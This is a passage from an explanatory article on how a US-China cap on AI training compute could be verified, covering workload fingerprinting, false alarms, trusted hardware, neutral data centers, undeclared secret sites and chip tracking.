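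Cankaya expects that checking only a model's total training FLOP would not be enough against covert development. The paper covers stricter rules than a compute cap, such as allowing only approved models to run, and the total is little help in checking compliance with those. For a plain cap, the total is what Alder wants to know. But a joint body would have to check what the machines had been doing to confirm that total, so it would need much of the same evidence as for the stricter rules.

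False alarms are a serious problem. A record may fail to match its fingerprint because someone cheated, a stray particle changed a bit in memory or the software made a mistake. Inspections lose much of their deterrent effect if a government can blame every mismatch on a malfunction, but treating every mismatch as a violation will soon make the agreement collapse. Cankaya envisages screening millions of workloads a day, so even one false mismatch per million would produce an alarm every day. The paper calls for testing the system to learn its usual errors, and for an agreed series of increasingly intrusive investigations to determine whether a mismatch was due to error or malice. It leaves the details of these investigations open, and they may be harder to negotiate than the cap itself.

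The two sides would also disagree about whose equipment to trust. Cankaya proposes having devices from different suppliers check the same evidence and compare results, so that neither government has to trust a complicated chip made by the other.

In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) proposes doing the final checks in a neutral data center that both sides oversee. Simpler versions already work among friendly parties. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic demonstrated that organizations can inspect code together and then run it on each other's private data without revealing the data. Harack thinks the existing technology is probably good enough for commercial models but warns against relying on it if the United States or China tried hard to break it. A more robust system would take a few years to develop.

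*AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, from the hardware firm Amodo, is more optimistic, though Amodo builds verification systems and would benefit from demand for them. It lists claims that the two countries might verify, including that certain chips only run finished models and do no training. Verifying that claim would be particularly useful for enforcing a cap, because inspectors could rule out large parts of a developer's hardware and concentrate on the rest.

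### Data centers that nobody declared

Critics of the working paper point out that a developer could evade any scheme based on declared sites by training at a secret one. If China built a data center that American inspectors did not know about, Elm could train there while its declared machines passed every test. Alder could do the same at a secret American site. Cankaya accepts the objection but treats it as a separate problem whose solutions are more political than technical.

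A secret run of 2×10^27 FLOP would occupy a 200,000-chip cluster for about 145 days. A site that size would use hundreds of megawatts of electricity, so foreign intelligence services would have a reasonable chance of noticing it. Many smaller sites would be much harder to find. The governments would therefore need to track the chips themselves, from the factory to the data center.

American export controls do some of this, because they give officials a reason to ask where advanced chips go. But they also encourage China to make its own chips, which the United States could not count without access to Chinese factories. AsiaOne quotes Bessent as saying that Chinese buyers had placed few orders for the best Nvidia chip they are allowed to buy, as China tries to build its own supply. He thought China was probably many years behind. As China's own supply grows, American export records will cover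 a smaller share of the chips Elm could use.

If Elm rented a cluster in a third country, neither Beijing nor Washington could give a joint inspection team access to it. That country would have to join the agreement or admit inspectors under a separate one. Until then, a joint body could truthfully certify only that it had found no run above 10^27 FLOP at the sites it was allowed to visit.
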